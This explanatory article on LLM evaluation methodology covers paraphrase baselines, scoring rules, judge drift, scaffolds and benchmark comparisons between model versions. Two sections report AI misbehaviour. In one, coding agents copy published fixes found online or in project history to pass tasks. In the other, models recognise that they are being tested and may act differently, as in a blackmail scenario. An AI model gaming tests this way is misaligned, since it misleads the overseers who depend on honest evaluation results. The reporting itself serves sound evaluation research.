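Yang and colleagues applied the method to MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had reported that language models' treatment decisions were sensitive to gender and writing style. The reanalysis used 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions about care. The four edits were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. Testing each combination of edit and question on two Llama models with five measures of change gave 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and none of those involved gender.

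The 120 tests cover only 24 separate comparisons, each tested on five measures. The five significant results come from two of these comparisons, both for colourful language in the smaller model. A comparison based on 100 descriptions can miss a modest effect, so the other results don't show that the edits had no effect.

Repeating the original prompt would not have been a sufficient control. In a separate check with ten answers per prompt, 14 of the 24 comparisons exceeded the variation from repeated sampling, but 12 of those 14 had not passed the paraphrase test. The two tests used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not fully explain why fewer comparisons passed the paraphrase test.

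The method can detect a real effect. In one check, swapping the patient's gender changed the answer to "Is this patient male?" 87% of the time in the smaller model and 96% in the larger. The method also detected gender bias in a task where the researchers expected it. Two Qwen models read 4,472 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the gendered words affected the answers more than paraphrasing did, on every measure.

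The bias was consistent but rarely changed an answer. Swapping a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor", log(p/(1 − p)), by about 0.5, enough to move a probability of 50% to 38%. But for most biographies the models' probabilities were already close to 0% or 100%, so in the larger model the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. An effect that small would have been almost impossible to detect in 100 patient descriptions.

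The biographies also show why direction matters. Suppose a gender swap and a paraphrase each change 14 answers in 100. If the swap changes all 14 from "treat" to "don't treat", and the paraphrase changes seven in each direction, the swap has revealed a bias that can't be seen by comparing the totals. JSD ignores direction too. This weakens another of the paper's null results, from 70 decisions about matters that affect people's lives. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.0 on average, but neither this nor any of 13 other demographic changes passed the paraphrase test. That test compared only the sizes of the shifts, so its null result is weak evidence against a bias in one direction.

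### When the edit changes the meaning in other ways

A paraphrase baseline accounts for changes in wording, but not for what else an edit implies. In Lin's example of a simulated shopper, researchers raised a product's price from $5 to $8, and the model inferred that competitors' prices and past prices were higher too. The resulting demand curve rose with price before it fell. Paraphrasing the $5 prompt would not have revealed this problem.

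The language of a prompt can be a confound of the same kind. In the cultural comparison that Lin criticises, the researchers addressed simulated Chinese participants in Chinese and simulated Americans in English. An evaluator can separate the two effects by running all four combinations of language and identity. Comparing identities within one language shows the effect of identity, and comparing languages for one identity shows the effect of language. If the effect of identity is larger in Chinese than in English, the evaluator should report it separately for each language.

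### Two models and five paraphrases

Baselines are also necessary for claims that one model is more sensitive to something than another. In the medical exam experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model changed twice as many answers after a gender swap as the 70-billion-parameter model (14.9% against 7.4%). But subtracting the percentage of answers that changed after a paraphrase leaves 0.8 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger. The smaller model was more sensitive to changes in the text generally, but there is no evidence here that it was more sensitive to gender.

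More often the claim is simply that model A does better than model B. The evaluator should then give both models the same set of paraphrases. Suppose each model answers 500 questions once in each of five wordings:

| Wording | Model A | Model B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 74% | +4 |
| 2 | 75% | 76% | −1 |
| 3 | 79% | 73% | +6 |
| 4 | 74% | 75% | −1 |
| 5 | 77% | 75% | +2 |
| Average | 76.6% | 74.6% | +2 |

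A leads by 2 points on average, but the ranking reverses in two of the five wordings. An evaluator who had used only wording 3 would have reported a 6-point lead, which would have been highly significant in the paired test for 500 questions.

The five gaps have a standard deviation of 3.1 points, so the standard error of their average is 3.1/√5, or 1.4 points. With only five wordings, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the average instead of 1.96. It runs from about −2 to +6 points, so either model could be better on average across wordings like these.

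Some reversals would occur even if wording made no difference. With the prediction noise from the earlier 500-question example, the gap would vary by about 1.2 points between runs of one prompt. If A's true lead were 2 points, B would score higher in about 5% of runs. Two reversals in five are more than that noise would normally produce. An evaluator can measure how often noise alone causes reversals by running one wording several times.

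More questions do little to help. If both models answer N questions in V wordings, the squared standard error of the gap is

SE² = ω²/N + σ_w²/V + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/(N × V)

The first and last terms contain the data noise and prediction noise from before. The new term, σ_w², is the variance across wordings of the true gap between the models. Only wordings that suit one model better than the other add to it.

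In the example, σ_w is about 2.8 points. With one wording, the standard error is 3.1 points for 500 questions and 2.9 for 5,000. Asking each of the original 500 questions in five wordings reduces the standard error to 1.5. Dividing the 500 questions among the five wordings reduces it to 1.8 and requires no extra answers. Messing points out that error from wording doesn't shrink as a test gets longer, so intervals that ignore it become more misleading with more data.

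How often rankings reverse depends on how the prompts are changed and how close the models' scores are. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found that a single alteration to the prompts changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases. But their alterations included typing errors and stray characters, which usually hurt performance more than paraphrases did, and they ran each test only once. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested 34 models on paraphrased questions. On MMLU, 28 of them scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original wording, but the order of the models stayed largely the same.

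A similar check works for questions without a correct answer. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) calculates three standard deviations for each question: across ten repeated samples, across 30 wordings, and between models. If answers vary more across wordings than between models, a ranking based on one wording means little.

### Choosing paraphrases and a baseline

All of this depends on paraphrases that keep the original meaning. If some change it, the baseline includes the effects of those changes as well as sensitivity to wording, and a real effect becomes harder to detect. In a medical description, replacing one word can make a symptom seem more serious or a patient less reliable. Messing requires all wordings to keep the same task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) adds that a rewording that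 introduces an extra grading criterion is a different test.

People can check whether paraphrases ask for the same task, but a paraphrase that passes this check can still affect the results. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026), annotators rated whether pairs of reworded grading instructions asked for the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. The paper also cites earlier work in which human annotators agreed less after their guidelines were paraphrased, even though they had confirmed that the task was the same. Some sensitivity to wording is therefore normal in people too.

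The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In the MedPerturb reanalysis, Yang and colleagues also tried adding a fixed, irrelevant sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment." On the question about managing at home, colourful language changed the smaller model's decisions 26 percentage points more often than this sentence did, but only 17 points more often than a matched paraphrase. For the larger model, the difference was 10 points against the fixed sentence, which was significant, and 2 points against the paraphrase, which was not. The paraphrase was the fairer comparison because the fixed sentence altered far fewer tokens than the colourful edits.

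Matching was much harder for large edits. Among edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target, and the rest changed too little. In contrast, 98% of the gender paraphrases matched, so the gender results are more secure than the style results. An evaluator should choose the baseline before seeing the results and also report the outcome under at least one alternative baseline.

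### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when the score came from the probabilities of the answer options. When an AI judge instead compared the model's written answer with the correct one, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. The average correlation between the rankings of four models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

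The same explanation may apply to part of Parupudi's result, because his data don't separate wrong answers from answers that the scoring program couldn't read. But better grading doesn't remove all sensitivity to wording. When Hua and colleagues had people grade a sample of answers, 27% of the questions still had a correct answer under some templates and a wrong one under others. An AI judge's scores also depend on how its instructions are worded. Subasic and colleagues found that a judge's scores agreed much less across five wordings of its instructions than across five runs of one wording.

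Evidence on recent reasoning models is mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on dilemmas such as whether to attend first to a dog or a painting left out in the rain. Two judges screened the paraphrases, and the models' choices did not shift by a statistically reliable amount across 262 matched prompts. In the medical exam experiment, rewording one sentence changed 14.1% of one reasoning model's answers and 6.0% of the other's, though part of that may be sampling noise. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested typing errors, not paraphrases, and found that they lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by an average of 14.7 percentage points with extended reasoning and about 9 points without it.

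Strong models also differ in how sensitive they are to wording. Romanou and colleagues measured how far scores fell from the original questions to the worst of several paraphrased versions. Averaged over six multiple-choice tests, the drop was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The choice of wording alone could therefore change the gap between these two models by about 5 points.

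## Test questions and scoring rules that create or hide a difference

Apart from how a test is worded, its questions and its rule for marking answers can each favour one model over another. A dispute about GPT-4 in 2023 involved both.

### The GPT-4 prime-number test

Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March and June 2023. One task had 500 questions such as "Is 17077 a prime number?", with an instruction to think step by step before answering yes or no. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older model, rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

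All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, added 500 composite numbers from the same range, 1,000 to 20,000. Each was the product of two primes greater than 30, so shortcuts such as looking at the last digit wouldn't work. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of the composite numbers prime too, while the June version called almost every number in both sets composite. GPT-4 seemed to have switched its default guess from prime to composite, and GPT-3.5 had switched the other way.

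The 2.4% was itself a clue. Tossing a coin gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so a score far below 50% points to a strong preference for one answer. Write π for the share of primes in the test, a for the share of primes that a model calls prime, and b for the share of composites that it calls composite:

score = π × a + (1 − π) × b

A model that ignores the number and says "prime" with probability g has a = g and b = 1 − g. Suppose g falls from 97.6% to 2.4% between versions:

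| Test | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only primes | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95.2 |
| Half primes, half composites | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Only composites | 2.4% | 97.6% | +95.2 |

Neither version can identify primes, yet the test can show a large drop, no change or a large gain. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting a and b separately or combining them as a + b − 1, known as Youden's index. The index is 0 for any model whose answers don't depend on the number, whichever answer it defaults to, and 1 for a model that is always right.

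### The revised figures

Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 composite numbers to their test. On the balanced test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version answered "composite" to 98.7% of the questions, as the critics had described, and its Youden's index was about 0.02. The March version's index was 0.68, so it was doing more than guessing. If it still classified about 97.6% of the primes correctly, it must have classified roughly 70% of the composites correctly.

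The two groups chose their composites differently, which probably explains the conflict. The researchers drew theirs uniformly, so many had small factors such as 3 or 5. The March version could often recognise those as composite, but seldom a number like 1,147, which is 31 × 37. It made mistakes even on easy numbers. In one printed answer, it wrongly gave 4,323 divided by 3 a remainder and therefore classified 4,323 as prime.

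The critics were therefore right that the choice of questions produced most of the apparent collapse, which shrank from 95 points to 33 on a balanced test. The remaining 33 points can't come from a swapped default alone, because that has no effect on a balanced test. A test could also reasonably match the actual share of primes, which is about 11% of the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. With that mix and the same values of a and b, the March version would score about 73% and the June version about 89%, because "composite" is usually the right answer.

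In *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, a workshop version of the study, the researchers attribute part of the fall to GPT-4 no longer following the instruction to think step by step. In the original test, the March version wrote 821 characters per answer on average and the June version wrote four. The revised study found a similar pattern when it asked how many "happy numbers" lie in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.)

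| GPT-4 version | Without step-by-step instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| March | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| June | 32.0% | 35.2% |

The March version did better only when the prompt asked for steps. Without that instruction, the June version did slightly better. Narayanan and Kapoor had also seen the June version skip its steps, but argued that this mattered little because the March version mostly listed possible divisors without dividing by them. Their results on hard composites fit that explanation, but the happy-number results suggest that written steps did help on other problems.

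On either account, the results show a change in GPT-4's behaviour and not a lost ability, since the June version mostly skipped its working.

### Separating format failures from wrong answers

The same study gave GPT-4 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, and asked for "the code only". The researchers submitted each output, exactly as written, to the site's automatic judge. The share that passed fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put its code between lines of backticks, which chat windows use to display code neatly but which the judge could not run. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study had not checked whether the code itself was correct. The revised study removed the added text and submitted the code again:

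| GPT-4 version | Output as written | Added text removed |
|---|---|---|
| March | 52% | 52% |
| June | 10% | 70% |

The 42-point fall became an 18-point rise. With only 50 problems, the standard error of that rise is about 10 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent. The June version may therefore not have been better at programming, but there is no sign that it was worse.

The format failures were still a problem for anyone whose software ran GPT-4's output directly. In June, 35 of the 50 programs were correct, but only five of those were in a usable form. An evaluator can report the shares of outputs that are right, wrong and unreadable. Scoring the outputs again after repairing their format shows how much of a gap in scores comes from the content. If following the format is part of the job, the score before repair is the relevant one.

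Dropping unreadable answers from the calculation can be more misleading than counting them as wrong. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity tests using ten models. On one task, the scoring program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were right. The official rule excluded the other 998, which gave a score of 100%; counting them as wrong would have given 0.2%. After the researchers standardised the procedure and generated new answers, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

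The share of answers with correct content is at least the share that are readable and correct, and at most that share plus the share that are unreadable. For Gemma-4 that range was 0.2% to 100%, so the original run gave almost no information about the model's knowledge.

Failed calls also need their own category. Another of the tests limited answers to five tokens, below the minimum of 16 that GPT-5.4's provider accepted. Every request failed, but the scoring program searched the error messages for answer letters and found enough accidental matches to give the model a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

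### Rules for finding the answer

A program usually has to find the final answer in a longer text, and its rule for doing so can change the score even when every answer is readable. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) used the model Qwen3-8B to answer 1,319 school mathematics problems, then scored the same saved answers under three rules. The score was 90.4% when the program took the last number in each answer and 87.9% when it took the number after a required marker. A looser search for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.6%, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

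Such errors don't cancel out when models write differently. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scoring program that took the last option mentioned in a response as its answer. If a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the program scored one of the rejected options. On one test, this gave a fine-tuned version a false advantage of 29.8 points. Similarly, when asked in March whether a number was prime, GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" first and then reason that it was prime, so scoring the first answer and scoring the last would give opposite results.

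The choice of method can also reverse a ranking. Berriche and colleagues scored one set of multiple-choice questions both from the models' written answers and from the probabilities they gave to the options:

| Model | Written answers | Option probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 85.9% | 59.2% |
| Gemma-4 | 45.7% | 86.6% |

Qwen3.6 leads by 40 points with one method and trails by 27 with the other. Neither method is always better, but the first column is more relevant to a company whose users will read written answers.

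A test designed for older models can penalise a newer one for writing in an unexpected way. The same test originally stopped each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the test cut it off before it reached an answer. Removing the rule and allowing enough room for the reasoning raised its score by 85.9 points.

Extracting answers from model outputs more accurately raises some models' scores and leaves others unchanged. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a competition on linguistic puzzles, improved parsing raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1 points, while runs that already had clean formatting kept their scores. When Berriche and colleagues standardised prompts, settings and scoring across all eight tests, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in at least one ranking. Their procedure also involves choices, such as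 using an AI judge, so the new rankings are more consistent but not necessarily correct.

### Judges that change between versions

AI judges can read answers in any format, but replacing a judge can look like a change in the model it scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Among them were five pairs of older and newer judges, and in every pair the newer one differed detectably in severity:

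| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A school that switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good groups of students would see a false decline of 133 points. The usual check on a judge, its correlation with human scores, would do little to reveal this, because adding a constant to every score or subtracting one doesn't change the correlation. All 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. Sunkavalli used hosted judges, so changes in how the models were served may have contributed to the shifts.

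A constant shift in a judge's scores is the easiest bias to correct. Calibrating each judge on 100 human-scored essays removed almost all of the false decline, on average. But the typical error on an individual essay, averaged over the judges, fell only from 191 points to 160. Asking the same judge to score an essay repeatedly makes its score more stable but doesn't remove its bias.

Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways a new judge's scores can differ from the old judge's. If the new judge shifts all scores by a similar amount, the evaluator can calibrate it. If it ranks the items differently, the evaluator has to score the old items again, because no adjustment of the old scores will reproduce the new ones. If it stops distinguishing between items, the evaluator shouldn't use it. Mistral-Small 3.2, which gave 93% of research proposals the same score, was in this last group, but its written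 comments still differed between proposals and its lists of defects still separated sound proposals from flawed ones.

Rescoring a fixed set of items can catch many of these changes. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the 19-point shift needed about 100. *Who Drifted* tested this approach on a switch from one Gemini judge to another. It detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. It also found that repeating an ordinary significance test whenever new data arrive, a common monitoring method, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

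### Judges that favour their own family

A judge can also favour text from models related to it. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from the same four families. No model judged its own answers.

The obvious way to measure favouritism is to compare how much a judge supports its own family with how much it supports the others. This gives a bias of 16 points for the Qwen judge and about zero for the Yi judge. But the other judges also tended to prefer Qwen's answers and to rate Yi's poorly, so the measure mixes favouritism with quality. A better method compares different judges on the same family's answers:

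| Answers from | Support from own family's judge | Support from other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Both judges favoured their own model family by 7.6 points. The average across all four families was 6.7 points, larger than most gaps between adjacent chatbots at the top of the AlpacaEval 2.0 ranking. Judges could more easily predict text from their own family, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that familiarity contributes to the effect.

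The judges also cared about order. In 55.4% of comparisons, swapping the two answers changed the winner.

No standard correction exists for a judge model's bias toward its own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers too highly even after controlling for quality, that two weaker Claude models barely did so, and that Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. When both answers come from versions of one model, a judge from that family might favour them equally, which would cancel the bias. This is less likely if the newest version judges its own answers against its predecessor's.

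### Grading old and new outputs together

The remedy for a changed grader is to score both sets of outputs again with the same one:

1. Collect the old version's saved outputs and the new version's outputs for the same questions.
2. Remove model names, dates and anything else that identifies the version, then shuffle the outputs.
3. Score them all with one fixed grader and one set of instructions. If the grader compares pairs, run each pair in both orders.
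4. Repeat with a grader from an unrelated model family.
5. Have people grade a sample without knowing which version wrote what.

Rescoring an output doesn't change its text, so any difference between the old and new scores comes from the grading, including the grader's random variation. Scoring some outputs twice with the same grader shows how large that variation is.

Suppose the old version scored 72 under the old grader and the new version scored 67 under the new one. If the new grader gives the old outputs 64, the new version is 3 points better under the same grader, and the change of grader accounts for the apparent loss. If the old grader is still available, it should score the new outputs too. A gap that appears under only one grader is weak evidence of a difference between the versions.

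A judge may still favour familiar writing after model names are removed, because each model's style remains. Regrading therefore needs a grader from another model family and some human grades. Regrading can't recover an answer that a length limit cut off.

### Leaked answers

A score can also rise because a model has found the answers. Many coding tests use real faults that programmers have already fixed, so the solution may be on the public web or in the project's saved history. In 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). In 57% of the attempts, the model had found the published fix online and copied it almost exactly, and in 9% it had searched the project's history for the fix.

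Cursor then closed both routes. It deleted the project history before each attempt and blocked internet access, except for downloads of standard software packages. These are the results on another test, SWE-bench Multilingual, with each model at its highest effort setting:

| Model | Standard access | Restricted access | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
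| Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |

The score rose by 14.8 points from Opus 4.6 to 4.8 with standard access, but by only 6.0 with restricted access, about 60% less. The gain from 4.7 to 4.8 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.6. Jain gives no error bars, and a 1.6-point gain could be due to chance.

The leak distorted the trend because it didn't help every version equally. If each version had gained 9 points from leaked answers, all the scores would have been too high, but the measured improvement between versions would have been correct. Restricting access also changed how models from different companies ranked. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 scored higher than GPT-5.5 with standard access, 79.2% to 77.8%, but lower with restricted access, 71.6% to 74.4%. Among the GPT models, the drop in score under restricted access didn't grow similarly from one version to the next.

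A model that copies a fix may also be able to write one. On SWE-bench Pro, the auditor judged that 63% of Opus 4.8's successes came from finding the fix, or about 55 points of its 87.1% score. Restricting access lowered the score by only 14.1 points. If the restriction affected only those tasks, the model could solve roughly three-quarters of them without the published fix.

The drop also reflects more than cheating, because the restrictions blocked legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation. The restrictions can't remove fixes that a model memorised in training, and these may help newer versions more. The size of the drop also depended on the prompt, and models looked for the answer more often when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject because it promotes its own private test, but its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench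 Pro, at 20.7 points.

### Models that recognise a test

A newer version may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. In one of Cursor's tasks, the agent tried to reproduce a fault from 2019 but found that the software on the test machine no longer had it. It inferred that someone had already fixed the fault, then searched for the fix.

Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters most in safety tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that recognition can bias results in either direction, since a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it thinks a simulation has no real consequences. Suppose two versions of a model each misbehave in 10% of the cases they take to be real and 2% of the cases they recognise as tests. If the old version recognises 20% of the tests and the new one 70%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from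 8.4% to 4.4%, although the two versions behave the same in real use.

There is good evidence that models can tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal states of all six models it studied differed between test prompts and prompts from real use. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than the company's earlier models did.

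The evidence that recognition changes behaviour is more mixed. Anthropic found only modest effects in Sonnet 5. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), experiments that altered models' internal sense of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

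Anthropic did not publish full results from three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had often stated that the scenarios were tests. Anthropic did not trust the model's behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real situation (quoted in Willison, 2025). An evaluator comparing two versions should therefore report how often each one mentions being tested. This count is a minimum for how often a version recognises a test, because a model can do so without mentioning it.

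## Scaffolds, settings and computing resources

When a model works as an agent, its score also depends on the scaffold that runs it, its reasoning effort, and the time and memory available. Two published scores often come from runs that differ in all of these, so differences between the models may explain little of the gap.

### How the setup changes what an agent can do

A scaffold controls what the model sees, which tools it has, how often it can try again and when it must stop. For example, if a web page fails to load, one scaffold might try again automatically, while another might show the model the error and let it decide what to do. A model that gives up easily will do badly only with the second scaffold.

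If the scaffold makes every important decision, the test can't measure differences between models. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found this problem in ComtradeBench, a test in which agents collect trade records from a data service with deliberate faults. The original scaffold automatically repeated failed requests, removed duplicate records and submitted the results. Claude and Kimi, models from two companies, both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

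The scoring was also flawed because it checked the form of a submission but not whether the records were correct. The researchers then left the decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones. Eight models now scored between 0 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. Better scoring alone would not have distinguished the models, because all seven tested in the original scaffold submitted identical data. The lowest new scores may understate how well those models handle errors, because each model also had to write out the full list of records and some may have failed at that instead.

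An agent's score therefore measures the whole system. It is evidence about the model only to the extent that the model makes the decisions the test is about.

Settings and computing resources also affect a model's outputs. With higher reasoning effort, a model writes more before it acts, which can lead to a better plan but takes more time and tokens. A time limit stops an agent even if it is close to a solution. A memory limit stops programs that exceed it, which can rule out some ways of solving a task. These factors interact, so extra reasoning might raise a model's score when the model has eight hours for a task but lower it when the model has ten minutes.

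### Three scaffolds on GAIA

GAIA is a set of tasks for general assistants that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models on 139 questions from its two easier levels, with three attempts at each question in each of three scaffolds:

- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool.
- **Planner-Actor-Rater:** the same model plays three roles, breaking the task into parts, carrying them out, and reviewing the progress.
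- **Planner-then-Executor:** the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then starts afresh and carries it out.

On the harder level, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of questions correctly in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater. The gap between the best and worst scaffold, in percentage points, varied widely between models:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
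| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this was true on Level 1 but not on Level 2.

Half of the 28-point gap depends on how the analysis treats a technical fault. During the Claude runs, Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the testing software couldn't read, which ended the attempt. About 18% of Opus's Level 2 attempts in Planner-Actor-Rater didn't finish, nearly all because of this fault. The 84% score excludes the affected attempts, which assumes they would have succeeded as often as the others. Counting them as wrong lowers the score to about 70% and the gap to 14 points. The fault arose when a model fetched a web page, so the affected attempts may not have been typical.

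The treatment of the fault also affects which model looks better on Level 2:

| | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7, lost attempts left out | 56% | 84% |
| Opus 4.7, lost attempts counted as wrong | 56% | 70% |

Gemini leads by 13 points in ReAct. In Planner-Actor-Rater, it trails by 9 points or leads by 5.

The scaffolds also differed in their tools. ReAct had a web browser where the other two had a search tool, and it had no text editor. On Level 2, Opus scored clearly higher in both of the other scaffolds than in ReAct, but the tools could account for much of the gap. Planner-Actor-Rater and Planner-then-Executor had the same tools, so comparing them avoids this confound. On Level 1, Haiku scored only 22.6% in Planner-then-Executor, clearly less than in Planner-Actor-Rater, so structure alone can matter.

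On Level 2, agents averaged 22 tool calls per attempt in ReAct and about 6 in Planner-then-Executor. Attempts with at least one tool error still ended in a correct answer 38% of the time in ReAct, compared with 57% in Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% in Planner-then-Executor. Planning or review may help agents recover, but an attempt with 22 tool calls also has more chances to run into several errors.

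Starace switched reasoning mode off for every model to control costs. That kept the comparison even, but the gaps between the models could differ when people use them with reasoning on.

### Safety scores in four configurations

Scaffolds can change measured behaviour as well as task success. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same questions from four safety tests, covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and knowing when to refuse. The study compared asking the questions directly with asking them through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 answers. One scaffold was a version of ReAct with a few simple tools. In another, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer. The third, map-reduce, split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately, and combined the results.

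For each model and test, Gringras took the difference between the highest and lowest of the four safety scores, then averaged these ranges across the tests. The average was 6.1 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 27.7 for DeepSeek V3.2, and between 13.6 and 17.3 for the other four models. Gemini 3 Pro's figure covers only three tests, because Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the sycophancy questions in its place. Chance alone would produce some difference between the highest and lowest scores, because a range is never negative.

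Map-reduce did most of the harm, lowering the share of safe answers by 7.3 points overall, while each of the other scaffolds lowered it by 0.8 points. But map-reduce also changed the test, because three of the four tests were multiple-choice and splitting a question usually removed the answer options from the parts. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness, which recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. The lower scores are real for anyone who uses map-reduce this way, but they are weak evidence that the scaffold made the models less safe in general.

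The overall figures average over large effects in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, but the average change across the five models tested was only 0.4 points.

The instructions inside a scaffold can matter more than the number of steps. In a follow-up, Gringras used a chain of four model calls and varied only what the instructions asked the model to review. The mildest instructions changed accuracy on the bias test by at most 4 points. Instructions to check aggressively for bias lowered it by 2 to 22 points, depending on the model. Much of the loss came from models replying more often that the answer could not be determined when it was in the passage.

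### Separating models from scaffolds on a leaderboard

Controlled experiments cover only a few models and scaffolds, whereas leaderboards cover many. Bulut tried to separate the contributions on leaderboards using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for comparing people who take tests. The method places agents and tasks on one scale:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

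Here p is the probability that an agent solves a task. If an agent's ability equals the task's difficulty, p is 50%. If its ability is higher by 1, p is 73%. The software estimates a task's difficulty from how often agents solve it, and an agent's ability from which tasks it solves. Bulut then split each agent's ability into three parts:

ability = model + scaffold + pairing

The model part is the same in every scaffold, and the scaffold part is the same for every model. The pairing part is whatever remains, such as the added effect of a scaffold that suits one model unusually well.

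This split is reliable only where models and scaffolds are crossed. Bulut found the overlapping part of SWE-bench Verified by removing every run whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold had only one model, then repeating the step until no such runs remained. This left 35 of the 166 runs, with ten models and ten scaffolds. The table gives each part's share of the variance in ability, with 95% intervals where Bulut calculated them:

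| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, overlapping runs | 81% (54–93) | 14% (2–39) | 5% (2–14) |
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 88% (82–93) | 8% (4–14) | 4% (2–6) |

The intervals for the 35 runs are wide because ten models and ten scaffolds are small samples. Using all 166 runs doesn't solve the problem, because most of the models appear in only one scaffold. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, 29 of the 55 models appear in more than one scaffold, so its narrower intervals are more trustworthy.

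The pairing share is also hard to interpret because it combines real compatibility between a model and a scaffold with luck and unlisted differences, such as a newer version of the scaffold or a larger number of attempts. Repeated submissions with the same model and scaffold names differed by more than measurement error could explain. None of the shares shows cause and effect, because teams choose and tune models and scaffolds together.

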